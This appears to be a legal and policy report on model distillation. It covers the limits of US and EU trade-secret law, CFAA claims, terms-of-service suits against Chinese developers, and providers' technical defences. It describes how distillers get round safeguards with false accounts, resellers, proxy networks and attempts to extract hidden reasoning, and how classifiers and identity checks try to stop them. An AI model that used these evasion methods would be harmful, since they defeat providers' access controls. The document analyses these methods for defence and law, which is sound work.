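This theory explains why providers feel that they have lost something even though their weights are safe. It also fits the part of *Compulife* that protects a collection whose individual items are public. But a court needs to know what information the defendant took, and "everything the model can do" is very broad. Trade-secret law normally allows a carmaker to study a rival's car and build one that drives the same way, even though this also captures much of the value of the rival's research.

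The provider would also have to prove that the answers were used to train a model. Companies also send large numbers of questions to other models to check their own, and Tishler notes that this can look like collecting training data. Musk said at the trial of his suit against OpenAI that it is "standard practice" to use other AIs to validate one's own. The provider's logs show what the customer asked and received, but not whether the answers went into a training set or a test report.

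The theory is even harder to apply to people who had no part in the distillation. A small company might build a product on an open model without knowing that the model's developer had distilled Claude. The company could be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained the secret improperly. A public accusation against the developer might give the company reason to ask, but there is no clear rule on this.

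### Reverse engineering in the European Union

EU law also protects information as a trade secret only if it is secret, has commercial value and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Jenkins doubts that an AI service's answers count as confidential when thousands of users can get them. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive generally allows people to reverse-engineer a product they have lawfully acquired, and Jenkins sees no obvious reason to treat questioning a public AI service differently.

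The directive gives contracts a clearer role than the US statute does. Recital 16, part of its introductory text, describes reverse engineering as lawful unless the parties have agreed otherwise. A provider's ban on reverse engineering might therefore carry more legal weight in the EU than in the United States. Tishler considers it an open question whether breaking such a ban turns reverse engineering into misappropriation under US law, and Henderson and Lemley think federal law would probably prevent a standard-form contract from having that effect.

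European law can also limit what such a contract may forbid. Jenkins questions whether some of Anthropic's terms are fair to consumers and compatible with competition rules. A distiller that lied to open an account would still have trouble claiming that it acquired the service lawfully. But the provider would have to show that it had a trade secret, as in the United States.

### Breaking a rule and getting around a ban

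The CFAA covers people who access a computer without authorisation, or who are allowed to use it but enter parts that are off limits to them. The provider does not need to own anything the user took.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant used his valid login to look up a licence plate in exchange for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), because he was entitled to use the database, even though he was not supposed to use it for that purpose.

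An outsider who breaks into a provider's network to copy weights still clearly violates the CFAA. An employee who was allowed to open the weights file and copied it for a rival may not have violated the CFAA, but has probably stolen a trade secret. A customer with a genuine account who trains a competing model may not have violated the CFAA either, because the customer, much like the police sergeant, was allowed to use the system. Henderson and Lemley conclude that breaking the terms of a public website is not enough for a CFAA claim. They also doubt that using a cleverly worded prompt to get output the model's developer wanted to block counts as hacking.

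The legal position changes once the provider closes the account and tells the customer not to come back. A customer that then returns under a false name has broken a rule about who may use the computer at all. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used other people's credentials to extract records kept behind a login on a state website that was otherwise open to the public.

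*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is closer to distillation. Power Ventures collected data from Facebook with users' permission, and continued after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP addresses. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that this continued access violated the CFAA, but that breaking the terms of use alone would not have. The decision predates *Van Buren*, but the two are easy to reconcile.

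Many distillers may fall between these cases. Anthropic's policy excludes Chinese-owned companies, so one that gives a false address when it first signs up has broken a rule about access, even though it has never been banned individually. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court left open whether a written policy is enough to make access unauthorised or whether the owner needs a technical barrier. A provider that checks identities, blocks known addresses and sends written notice will have a better case than one that relies only on its terms. If the company used a reseller's account, the provider would also have to link the company to the deception.

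Winning a CFAA claim does not make the provider the owner of the answers. The statute mainly compensates for the cost of investigating and repairing harm to computers. It probably does not cover profits lost to the student model or allow a court to stop people from running that model.

### Terms that protect what nobody owns

Most providers therefore rely on their terms of service instead. Henderson and Lemley object that a provider with no copyright in the answers is using a contract to create a very similar right. Under a rule known as pre-emption, US federal law prevents states from creating rights equivalent to copyright, and contract law is state law. A state court or legislature may therefore be unable to enforce a ban on copying and learning from text that copyright does not protect.

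Henderson and Lemley rely mainly on two cases. The website Genius displayed song lyrics that it did not own, under terms that forbade visitors to copy them for commercial purposes. When Genius sued Google for using the lyrics, a federal appeals court in New York held in 2022 that federal copyright law pre-empted the contract claim. Henderson and Lemley consider this case almost identical to distillation. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup in California refused to let the social network X use its terms to control copying of public posts that belonged to its users.

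Other courts disagree about contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), another federal appeals court reasoned that a contract is not equivalent to a copyright because it binds only the people who accept it, while a copyright binds everyone. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that courts following *ProCD* may enforce contractual bans on distillation if the contracts are valid.

A provider could also use the authorship problem to argue against pre-emption. Pre-emption applies only to the kinds of work that copyright law covers, and Henderson and Lemley note that no court had decided whether machine-written text is one of them. If it is not, the states may be free to protect it. The distiller would answer that Congress left such text out of copyright so that people could use it.

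The provider also has an argument that Genius lacked. It must run an expensive model to answer each customer's request, so its terms look partly like conditions on a service. Henderson and Lemley accept that providers sell access to computing power, but reply that a company's freedom to refuse a customer does not entitle it to impose any condition it likes. That is a fair objection to bans on competition, but a less persuasive one to a rule against false accounts, which has nothing to do with copying.

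Even a valid contract binds only those who accept it, so Anthropic's terms do not bind a developer who simply finds a million Claude answers in a public dataset. Anthropic also has no copyright in those answers that it could use to stop the developer from training on them.

### The fairness objection

AI companies trained their models on other people's books, articles and code, often without permission. Jenkins finds it hard to take Anthropic's complaint seriously because authors and artists have been making nearly the same complaint about AI companies. Henderson and Lemley describe an "uncomfortable asymmetry" in which providers could use the world's data freely while controlling what others do with their models' answers.

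This objection is not a general defence, so a company that steals weights cannot escape liability by showing that the victim once downloaded pirated books. US courts can refuse an injunction to a claimant who has behaved badly, but normally only if the bad behaviour is closely connected with the claim. The conduct may also differ, because a company that copies a public web page may never have accepted any terms or lied about who it was, while the distillers did both, according to Anthropic. But some AI companies have also been accused of ignoring websites' terms.

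The objection has more legal force when providers have to take inconsistent positions. They argue that training on copyrighted works is fair use, a use the law allows without permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge Alsup agreed that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but he did not excuse its keeping a library of pirated copies. A distiller could make the same fair-use argument even if copyright protected the provider's answers. The distiller might still lose if its model directly replaced the provider's in the market, because courts are less willing to excuse copying that does that.

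Fairness also affects pre-emption. A judge who thinks providers are trying to deny others a freedom they claim for themselves may be more willing to hold that federal law overrides their terms. Henderson and Lemley think this could discourage companies from suing at all. If a company strengthens website terms to stop a distiller, publishers could use the same precedent against the company's own data collection.

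| Right | Copied weights or code | Collected answers | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Protects human-written code; weights are doubtful | The provider usually owns nothing | Human authorship |
| Law on technical locks | May apply if someone breaks a lock on copyrighted code | Fits badly, because the provider sends the answers | There must be a copyrighted work behind the lock |
| Patent | Applies if running the model uses a patented design | Possible only if the patent specifically covers distillation | Proving which teacher the student learned from; training abroad |
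| Trade secret (US) | Strong | Doubtful, but better for hidden reasoning | For files, proving the rival's role; for answers, secrecy and reverse engineering |
| Trade secret (EU) | Strong | Doubtful, though a contract can forbid reverse engineering | Secrecy and the validity of the contract term |
| CFAA | Strong against an outside intruder; weak against an employee with access | Weak if the user only broke a term; plausible if the user returned after a ban | Proving that the access itself was unauthorised |

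## Suing a foreign developer for breaking terms of service

A contract claim does not depend on who owns a model's answers. The provider has to show that the other side agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss by doing so. All of this is hard to prove against a developer in China, and even a provider that wins may struggle to collect, because the developer may keep all its money there. No American provider appears to have brought such a case by early December 2026.

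### What the terms forbid

Anthropic's commercial terms, which cover API customers, forbid using the service "to train competing AI models", reselling it without approval, or helping anyone else do either. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover individual subscribers, contain a similar ban and also forbid most automated use.

Under OpenAI's 2025 services agreement, customers may not trade API keys, get around usage limits, or "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with the company's products. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, apparently an older version, made exceptions for using output to train in-house models that sort data and to fine-tune models on OpenAI's own platform. Google's terms for the Gemini API include a similar ban on competing models.

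OpenAI's terms restrict what a customer does with the answers, while Anthropic's commercial terms restrict the purpose for which a customer uses the service. If a company collects answers for its support staff and decides a year later to train a rival model on them, it has clearly broken OpenAI's rule, but Anthropic might have to argue about what the company intended when it asked the questions.

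Both companies also exclude China. OpenAI's products are unavailable there, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), and Anthropic's commercial terms incorporate its list of supported countries. Anthropic's ban on foreign-owned companies, added in September 2025, applies "regardless of where they operate". The ban covers control, of which majority ownership is only one example, so a Chinese investor who controls a company through a smaller stake might also trigger it.

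### Who accepted the terms

Suppose a developer in Chengdu has no office in the United States and wants answers from an American provider whose terms match Anthropic's. The developer pays a reseller in Singapore, which opens 4,000 API accounts under false names and passes on 10 million requests. The provider receives $4 million in fees, or $1,000 per account, before it notices and closes the accounts. The developer then trains a model and publishes the weights.

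Somebody accepted the terms for each account, and US courts usually enforce click-through contracts if the screen made the terms reasonably obvious. Anthropic's commercial terms take effect when the customer clicks to accept them or first uses the service, whichever comes first. The provider can therefore show that contracts exist, although they were made under false names.

The provider must prove who acted, under which account, with what intent and with what measurable harm, according to Monash Lens. To link the accounts to the developer, it has to rely on payment records, network addresses and the content of the requests. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Other providers may be able to help, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about distillers,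 according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). In the United States, a civil claimant normally has to show only that its version of events is more likely true than not.

A US court has already drawn this kind of inference against a foreign company. In *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*, the Israeli spyware maker NSO argued that nobody had shown it accepted WhatsApp's terms. The judge rejected this argument in December 2024 because NSO had no plausible explanation of how it could have obtained the software without agreeing to them. However, NSO had used WhatsApp directly, whereas the Chengdu developer can argue that the reseller held the accounts and accepted the terms.

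### Binding a company that never signed

The provider could sue the reseller, which clearly broke the bans on resale and on helping others train a rival model. But a reseller that operates through false accounts may have few assets in its own name, so the provider will want to sue the developer.

If the reseller acted on the developer's instructions and for its benefit, a court may treat it as the developer's agent. A reseller that buys access wholesale and sells it to anyone is more like an independent business. US courts have also held companies to terms when they knew about them and kept taking the benefits. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio queried a database every day and admitted that it knew the conditions. A warning letter would therefore help the provider's case if the developer kept using the service afterwards.

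These arguments are much weaker if the developer only bought a file of old conversations from the reseller and never used the service. Courts also read terms narrowly. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a California judge found that Meta's terms did not prohibit Bright Data from collecting public pages while logged out, even though it had Meta accounts.

The provider could instead sue the developer for inducing the reseller to break its contract. This is a tort, a civil wrong that can apply even if the developer never agreed to the provider's terms. The developer is liable only if it knew about the contract and either intended the breach or knew it was almost certain to follow. Paying a middleman for a service the provider refuses to sell in China is fair evidence of both.

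### Pre-emption and loss

If the developer defends the case, it will argue that federal copyright law pre-empts the ban on training rival models. Courts are divided, and Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competition to fare even worse than rules on responsible use. A careful provider would therefore base its contract claim mainly on the false names, the resale and the breach of the regional ban, which have little to do with copying. It would have to frame its tort claim just as carefully, because pre-emption can also defeat state tort claims.

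But those breaches cause little loss by themselves. The provider received $4 million for its answers and spent some money finding and closing the accounts. Its main complaint is that a competitor may take its customers with a model trained on those answers. To recover for that loss, it has to rely on the ban most exposed to pre-emption.

The provider would also have to show how much business it lost because the developer trained on its answers. The developer might have built a slightly worse model without them, and researchers disagree about how much distillation contributes. The provider can't easily claim the price of a training licence either, because it would never have sold one to a Chinese company. Hulse and colleagues consider it unsettled whether a provider can recover lost profits for this kind of breach.

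Anthropic's own commercial terms add to the difficulty by excluding lost profits and limiting damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Both limits protect the customer as well as Anthropic, with no exception for a customer who trains a rival model. Under these terms, the Chengdu provider could recover at most $4 million in contract if all the accounts count as one customer, or $1,000 from each if they do not. OpenAI's 2025 agreement is better for a provider because it allows lost profits when a customer breaks the restrictions and removes the cap for wilful misconduct.

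California law does not let anyone exclude liability in advance for fraud or deliberate injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), however, the California Supreme Court held that parties may limit damages for a simple breach of contract. The provider would therefore have to prove a separate wrong, such as fraud in opening the accounts, to recover more than the cap in its own terms allows. The developer can hardly rely on that cap if it denies ever accepting the terms.

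The jury awarded WhatsApp only about $445,000 for the cost of responding to NSO's intrusion, and $167 million in punitive damages, which the judge later reduced to about $4 million. California does not allow punitive damages for breach of contract, so that part of the award depended on WhatsApp's hacking claims.

The provider might prefer an order against the student model. In Anthropic's consumer terms, users agree that a breach causes irreparable harm and that Anthropic need not prove actual damage to get an injunction. The clause may help, but it does not bind a court. An order to stay off the service adds little once the provider has closed the accounts, and Hulse and colleagues regard an order against using the trained model as an open question. Even if a court granted one, it could not recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

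### Arbitration or a court

Anthropic's commercial customers outside Europe must arbitrate disputes in San Francisco, after giving notice and waiting 45 days, while consumer disputes go to the courts there. Distillers have used both API access and pooled subscriptions, so Anthropic could have to pursue a single campaign in both arbitration and court. OpenAI's *Business Terms* also require arbitration but let either side ask a court for an injunction against unauthorised use. Anthropic's commercial terms allow a similar request.

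Arbitration has advantages for the provider. The arbitrator decides whether pre-emption defeats the claim, and a US court will not normally set aside an award because the arbitrator got the law wrong. Arbitration is also usually private and sets no binding precedent, so publishers would find it hard to use the result against the provider's own data collection.

Arbitration depends on consent. If the developer says it never agreed to arbitrate, a US judge will usually decide whether it did, and a Chinese judge can review that question later. An arbitrator also has less power than a court to make outsiders, such as payment companies, hand over documents.

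### Jurisdiction and service

A court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the particular defendant. A developer that accepted Anthropic's consumer terms has consented to the San Francisco courts. Otherwise, the provider has to show that the developer directed its conduct at the place where the court sits. In the NSO case, the judge relied partly on NSO's use of WhatsApp servers in California. The Chengdu developer's requests may have gone to a data centre in Oregon or Ireland, so the provider should check its logs before making the same argument.

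If a foreign defendant has contacts across the United States but not enough in any one state, a federal rule lets a court count those contacts together. The rule applies only to claims under federal law, and a contract claim arises under state law. The provider would therefore have good reason to add a CFAA claim, which Sokhansanj considers more promising against mass distillation anyway.

The provider must also serve the developer with the court papers. Under the Hague Service Convention of 1965, it sends them to China's Ministry of Justice, which arranges delivery through the Chinese courts. This often takes many months. China objects to service by post, and US courts disagree about whether they may allow service by email. If at least six months pass without a certificate of service, despite every reasonable effort to get one, the convention lets the US judge decide the case without the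 developer.

The parties can agree in their contract to a simpler method of service. In *Rockefeller v. SinoType* (2020), a Chinese company had agreed to receive notices by courier and then ignored a Los Angeles arbitration that ended in a $414 million award against it. The California Supreme Court held that the Hague Service Convention did not apply, because the company had waived formal service. Anthropic's commercial terms do not use this option, since they allow email for ordinary notices but not for demands to arbitrate or requests for an injunction.

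### Evidence in China

The provider has its own logs, but the developer has the training data, the reseller's invoices and any messages in which its engineers discussed them. US judges can order a defendant to produce such records even if foreign law forbids it, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Aérospatiale* (1987). But a developer in China that obeys such an order may break Chinese law. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in the country to give data stored there to a foreign court without official approval, and a separate law has a similar rule for personal information.

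The official way to get evidence from China is the Hague Evidence Convention, under which a US court asks the Chinese authorities to collect it. China accepts pretrial document requests only if they name specific documents with a direct and close connection to the case. A provider that has never seen the developer's training records will struggle to name the ones it needs. Chinese law also forbids foreigners to gather evidence in China without permission, so the provider's lawyers would need permission to question the developer's engineers there.

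A US judge can punish a party that withholds evidence, and one did so when NSO failed to produce its source code properly. In serious cases, the judge can treat disputed facts as proved. This threat is strong only against a developer that has come to court to defend itself.

### Collecting in China

A developer with no assets or operations in the United States may well ignore the case. The provider can then ask for a default judgment. The judge would accept most of the provider's factual claims but would still check jurisdiction and require proof of the amount of damages.

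To collect in China, the provider would need a Chinese court to recognise the judgment. The two countries have no treaty on this, so recognition depends on reciprocity. A court in Wuhan recognised a Los Angeles judgment on that basis in 2017. In 2022, the Supreme People's Court issued guidance that made reciprocity easier to establish, but the guidance excludes intellectual-property and unfair-competition cases. The provider would therefore have to present its judgment as an ordinary contract debt, while the developer would argue that the case is an intellectual-property dispute. The guidance also lets courts refuse damages that clearly exceed the actual loss.

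A Chinese court must also refuse to recognize a US judgment if the developer was not lawfully summoned. A provider that persuades a US judge to allow service by email may save a year but be unable to enforce the judgment in China.

The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 does not apply between the United States and China, because the United States has signed but not ratified it and China has not joined. If both countries did join, a plain contract judgment might qualify, but a judgment based on trade secrets might not, because the convention excludes intellectual property.

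An arbitral award is easier to enforce. China joined the New York Convention in 1987, and its courts may refuse a foreign award only for reasons the convention lists, such as the lack of a valid arbitration agreement, lack of proper notice or conflict with public policy. Before refusing, a lower court must report the case to a higher court, and the Supreme People's Court must approve any refusal. The provider could also enforce the award in Singapore and most other countries.

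However, the main weakness of the Chengdu case is the lack of an agreement. The New York Convention requires an arbitration agreement in writing, so the provider would have to persuade a Chinese judge that someone who typed a false name in Singapore bound a company in Chengdu to one.

| | US court judgment | Arbitral award from San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for recognition in China | Reciprocity | New York Convention |
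| Developer never accepted the terms | Tort claims remain possible if the court has jurisdiction | Usually fatal |
| Notice to the developer | Hague Service Convention | Method in the contract or arbitration rules, if it gives proper notice |
| Mistake about pre-emption | Either side can appeal | Courts will rarely correct it |
| Damages far above the loss | Chinese court may refuse the excess | Possible public-policy objection |

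### Motorola v. Hytera

Motorola's case against Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, is the best-known example of an American company pursuing a Chinese competitor through US courts. Hytera hired three engineers from Motorola's office in Malaysia, who brought thousands of confidential files with them, including source code. Motorola sued in Chicago in 2017. A jury awarded it $764.6 million in 2020, which the judge reduced to $543.7 million. About $407 million of the reduced award was for the trade secret claims, and two-thirds of that was punitive damages.

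The federal trade-secret statute covers conduct abroad if someone commits an act in furtherance of the theft in the United States. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that Hytera had done so by promoting its radios at American trade shows, so Motorola could recover Hytera's profits from sales around the world. The court would not extend copyright law in the same way, and told the trial judge to remove foreign sales from the copyright damages.

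A distiller might satisfy the rule by sending its questions to servers in Virginia, even if it never attends a trade show. But a provider can use the rule only if it has a trade secret, and it is doubtful that ordinary answers qualify as one. The rule does not apply to breach of contract.

Collecting the money was slow. Hytera's US subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy about three months after the verdict. In England, Motorola obtained an order freezing some of Hytera's assets, but the Court of Appeal cancelled it in 2021 because Motorola's key evidence came from confidential settlement talks. The Chicago judge ordered Hytera to deposit royalties on its continuing sales in a court account. Hytera paid about $56 million in September 2023, after the judge held it in contempt.

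Hytera had also asked a court in Shenzhen to declare that its redesigned radios did not infringe Motorola's rights. The US judge ordered it to withdraw that case. When Hytera had not done so by April 2024, she fined it $1 million a day and banned it from selling two-way radios anywhere in the world. Hytera moved to comply within days, and the appeals court suspended the penalties two weeks later. Hytera had a reason to obey because it wanted to keep its American dealers and customers, even though an American judge can't seize anything in Shenzhen.

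Alibaba is in a similar position, since its shares trade in New York and it runs data centres in the United States. By contrast, an independent laboratory that publishes its weights may have no American office, and it earns nothing when Americans download the model. If it sells API access to foreign customers, a US court might be able to freeze payments that pass through American companies, as courts often do with the marketplace accounts of Chinese sellers accused of counterfeiting.

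### Suing in China

A provider could avoid the problems of serving a Chinese developer from abroad and having a foreign judgment recognized in China by suing the developer there. The provider's own terms would hinder a contract claim, since they require disputes to be heard in California. A claim under China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which Chinese courts have already applied to AI models, would have a better chance.

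In 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a ruling for Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, against the operator of the camera app B612. Both apps had an effect that turned users into comic-book characters. The court found that the two models had very similar structures and parameters, and that B612's operator could not show it had developed its own. It held that Douyin's investment in building and training its model gave it a protectable competitive interest in the model's structure and parameters, so Douyin did not need a copyright or patent in the parameters.

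This reasoning would help an American provider whose weights were found in a Chinese product. It would be much less useful against distillation, which need not copy the model's structure or parameters.

Chinese courts have also used the law against companies that take a competitor's data on a large scale, as when the search company Baidu displayed user reviews from the website Dianping. The revised law, in force since October 2025, forbids businesses to use fraud or get around technical protections to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds. A reseller's use of false accounts fits that description well. It is less clear whether a provider "holds" the answers its model writes on request, though it keeps copies in its logs.

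The provider would still face difficulties in a Chinese court. It does not sell in China, so the developer would ask what business it had lost there. The provider would also be asking the court to protect a service that excludes companies because they are Chinese-owned, which could prompt a counterclaim under China's countersanctions law. And it would have to give the court, and probably the developer, detailed evidence of how it traced the accounts.

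### Why providers have not sued

Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that no model developer had sought damages or an injunction to enforce its terms, "likely for good reason". The larger distillation campaigns reported in 2026 do not seem to have changed this, though an arbitration could be under way without outsiders knowing. Anthropic took its complaint about Alibaba to US senators (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In February it had called for "rapid, coordinated action" by companies and policymakers (Fortune, 2026).

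Henderson and Lemley attribute the absence of lawsuits to doubts about whether the terms are enforceable. Just Security stresses that distillers face no meaningful legal or commercial consequences, and that even criminal charges against people in China would be hard to enforce. Hulse and colleagues add that cutting off a user's API access is faster and more effective than getting an injunction.

A lawsuit would also create risks for the provider. To prove who ran the accounts, the provider would have to explain how it detects distillers, and the developer could use that information to hide better next time. The developer would also ask how the provider trained its own models. Anthropic has already agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, and is unlikely to want more questions about its training.

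These reasons are weaker for a defendant like Alibaba, which has American assets, than for a small laboratory. A provider that wanted a test case could also start by suing a reseller with a bank account in Singapore. The reseller accepted the terms, and a ban on resale has little to do with copyright. The provider would probably recover little money, but it might obtain the reseller's customer records, which are the evidence it needs against the developer.

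## What companies can do without a court

A provider that suspects a customer of distillation can refuse service without suing, so it does not have to serve papers in China or prove what it lost. But it must judge from incomplete evidence which customers are distilling its model, and an honest customer who loses access by mistake has little practical recourse.

### How providers enforce their terms

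Providers can check customers' identities before opening accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic strengthened these checks for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers had most often used those programmes to set up false accounts. To enforce a ban on Chinese-owned companies, a provider also needs company records, because a payment card identifies a customer but not the owner of the customer's employer.

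Once an account is open, the provider can look for unusual use. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, subscriptions whose usage is out of proportion to their price, and usage volumes typical of a large enterprise. Anthropic also looks for coordinated activity across many accounts, because a single prompt rarely reveals much.

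Honest customers can show the same signs. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) describes the common methods of distillation and notes that each also has harmless uses. For example, a university testing a tutoring program might ask for worked reasoning on thousands of science problems, or a software company might have a strong model grade a weaker one's answers every night.

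Providers can also make answers less useful for training by hiding the model's reasoning or showing only a summary of it. If they suspect a customer, they can lower its usage limits, block particular requests or close the account. Closing accounts one at a time has limited effect against a large reseller because a new account soon replaces each banned one, as Anthropic found.

### Anthropic's October measures

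Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) gives an early estimate that distillers now get 90% to 99% less data. The company focused on protecting Claude's reasoning, which it considers more attractive to distillers than the final answers.

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许) reports a test of how much that reasoning helps a student model. A student trained on the complete reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. When trained on summaries of the reasoning instead, it solved 71.8%, or 43 fewer problems. The test measures only the benefit of complete reasoning over summaries. Measuring how much the student learned from the summaries would also require its score before training.

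Anthropic's API gives customers Claude's reasoning only as an encrypted record, which their software sends back with the next request so that Claude can continue. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* sets out new limits on reusing these records. On several recent models, a record works only for the account that created it or a linked one. Another limit is that the rest of the conversation must be unchanged. This limit first applied to API accounts opened since 31 August, where Anthropic saw the most abuse, and covers all API accounts on its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. It also applies to customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

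Anthropic also uses a classifier, a program that separates suspicious requests from ordinary ones, to block attempts to extract reasoning. According to 许, the company says the classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate use, a measure known as the false-positive rate. Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that make repeated attempts. Since 24 September, it has also charged for blocked requests if the safeguard that blocked them has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. It has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began.

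The company admits that these measures have drawbacks. Some developers have to update their software, particularly if it shortens long conversations to save money. Until they do, they can have the API discard the affected records, but Claude may then use significantly more tokens. The classifier also blocks a few legitimate requests, which customers still pay for.

Anthropic says it also gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid use. At its 2025 list prices of $3 to $25 per million tokens, each trillion tokens would have brought in $3 million to $25 million.

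The claimed reduction of 90% to 99% is a wide range, since ten times as much data gets through at the low end as at the high end. If the same cut applied to the 151 million exchanges in Alibaba's later campaign, between 1.5 million and 15 million would remain. Lambert's typical set of prompts for distillation has about a million. This comparison is rough because Anthropic measured reasoning rather than exchanges. Anthropic also can't count extraction it doesn't detect, so the true reduction may be smaller.

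### What a 0.1% false-positive rate means

If a provider uses a classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate to check one million honest customers once each, it will wrongly flag 1,000 of them.

The number of mistakes is much larger if the classifier checks every request. If each customer sends 100 requests a day, the provider receives 100 million and wrongly blocks 100,000 of them. If these mistakes were random, almost one customer in ten would have a request blocked on any given day. In practice, the mistakes probably fall mostly on people whose work resembles distillation, so a few customers would have requests blocked constantly and the rest would rarely notice a problem, if ever.

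A flag is also more reliable when more accounts are used for distillation. Suppose the classifier classifies whole accounts and catches 90% of those used for distillation. If there are 1,000 such accounts, it flags 900 of them along with the 1,000 honest customers, so more than half of the flagged accounts belong to honest customers. If there are 25,000, about as many as in the first reported Alibaba campaign, it flags 22,500, and honest customers hold about 4% of the flagged accounts.

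Closing every flagged account would harm the same 1,000 honest customers in both cases, but would stop far less distillation in the first case. A provider therefore has good reason to look for other evidence, such as shared payment details, before closing an account.

### Signs of an effect in China

The delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5 is the most specific sign that such safeguards have held back a Chinese developer. But only one of the two anonymous sources in The Business Times blamed the delay on safeguards, and only in part.

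The delay could have other causes. The same person said Z.AI had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, so training was apparently still under way in late November. GLM-5.5 is about four times as large as the model behind GLM-5.4, and a project of that size can run late for many reasons. Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Z.AI has also been starting up its own data centre with Chinese chips. If Z.AI has moved any of the training there, adapting its software to the new chips could also have taken time.

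Constantin also cites a person familiar with Moonshot who told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed the company's work. Anonymous sources may have their own reasons to blame foreign companies for a delay, but their accounts agree with measurements from Anthropic, which is on the other side of the dispute. The safeguards therefore probably had some effect, though its size is unknown.

### Moving to another provider

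According to the same Reuters report, Moonshot has begun distilling models from Google and Meta because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to copy and because Google's and Meta's latest releases are attractive substitutes. Moonshot seems to have increased its distillation of Google's models rather than just started it, since the September advisory already listed several Gemini models that it had distilled.

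If Chinese developers collect 90% fewer answers from Anthropic's models, the total number they collect may therefore fall by much less. They may lose some quality by switching to other teacher models.

For this reason, Anthropic has asked other model developers and platforms to adopt similar defences. It acknowledges that they often have an incentive not to, because safeguards are expensive and distillers are paying customers. A provider with spare computing power may welcome customers that Anthropic has turned away.

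*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to Donald Trump, has suggested that company defences could reduce the need for immediate government intervention. His argument would be more convincing if every leading provider had strong defences.

Cloud platforms would also have to help enforce Anthropic's terms, because they may know more than Anthropic about who is paying when a customer buys Claude through them. They would have to check who owns their customers, report suspicious accounts and stop banned customers from returning under other names. This could be awkward for Google, which sells access to Claude and also competes with Anthropic.

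Aggregators, which are resellers that offer many companies' models through a single API, would have to tell each provider which requests come from the same customer. The September advisory says third-party aggregators automatically obscure information about their users. Honest customers may want that privacy, so an aggregator that stops offering it could lose business. "Transfer stations" that exist to get around regional bans have no reason to cooperate, and a provider can only try to cut them off.

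### Sharing information with competitors

A distiller that spreads its requests across several providers may look ordinary to each of them, but together they could recognise the campaign. Anthropic says other companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms helped confirm some of its February findings.

The Frontier Model Forum's public brief describes methods of distillation and the skills that distillers target, such as coding and scientific reasoning, but it does not identify companies or accounts. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that providers would benefit from exchanging more specific information in real time, including new techniques and the signs of fraudulent account networks. Companies coordinate to some extent through the Forum, but Bloomberg reported in April that this coordination remained limited because they were unsure what antitrust guidance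 allowed.

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Some agreements, such as price fixing, are automatically unlawful. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Just Security expects narrow sharing of information about distillation to pass this test, but companies would have to analyse each case, and cautious lawyers will slow them down.

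If OpenAI tells Anthropic that 500 false accounts used the same payment details, neither company learns much about the other's business. The antitrust risk is greater if they exchange customers' names and spending, or if they agree not to serve a particular company. A court could see such an agreement as competitors deciding together whom to sell to.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission addressed a similar problem in 2014 by saying that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". It is unclear how far that statement covers distillation, since distillers mostly log in to accounts instead of breaking into computers. The Law Reform Institute, a US organisation, has asked the two agencies for new guidance, and Congress could protect information sharing by statute. In April, the White House promised to tell American AI companies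 what it knows about foreign campaigns, so a provider could learn about a campaign without asking a competitor.

### Researchers and users abroad

Anthropic bans Chinese-owned companies from using Claude, citing national security. The ban covers everyone at such a company, whatever they use Claude for. A programmer in Germany may therefore lose access because a Chinese group has bought her employer, even if she has never trained a model.

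Closing a reseller's accounts also cuts off its ordinary customers in China. Many of them may only want help with their work, though they too are getting around the regional ban.

Researchers and small developers elsewhere object that poorly targeted measures could keep legitimate open models from competing. Sokhansanj supports closing accounts that use false identities, but gives the same warning. Lawful distillation can help prevent a few companies with large amounts of computing power and user data from dominating AI. Providers can reply that small developers may still distil open models whose licences allow it, which the Frontier Model Forum counts as authorised distillation. But that does not help a developer whose model needs a skill that only the leading closed models have.

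### Altering answers without telling the customer

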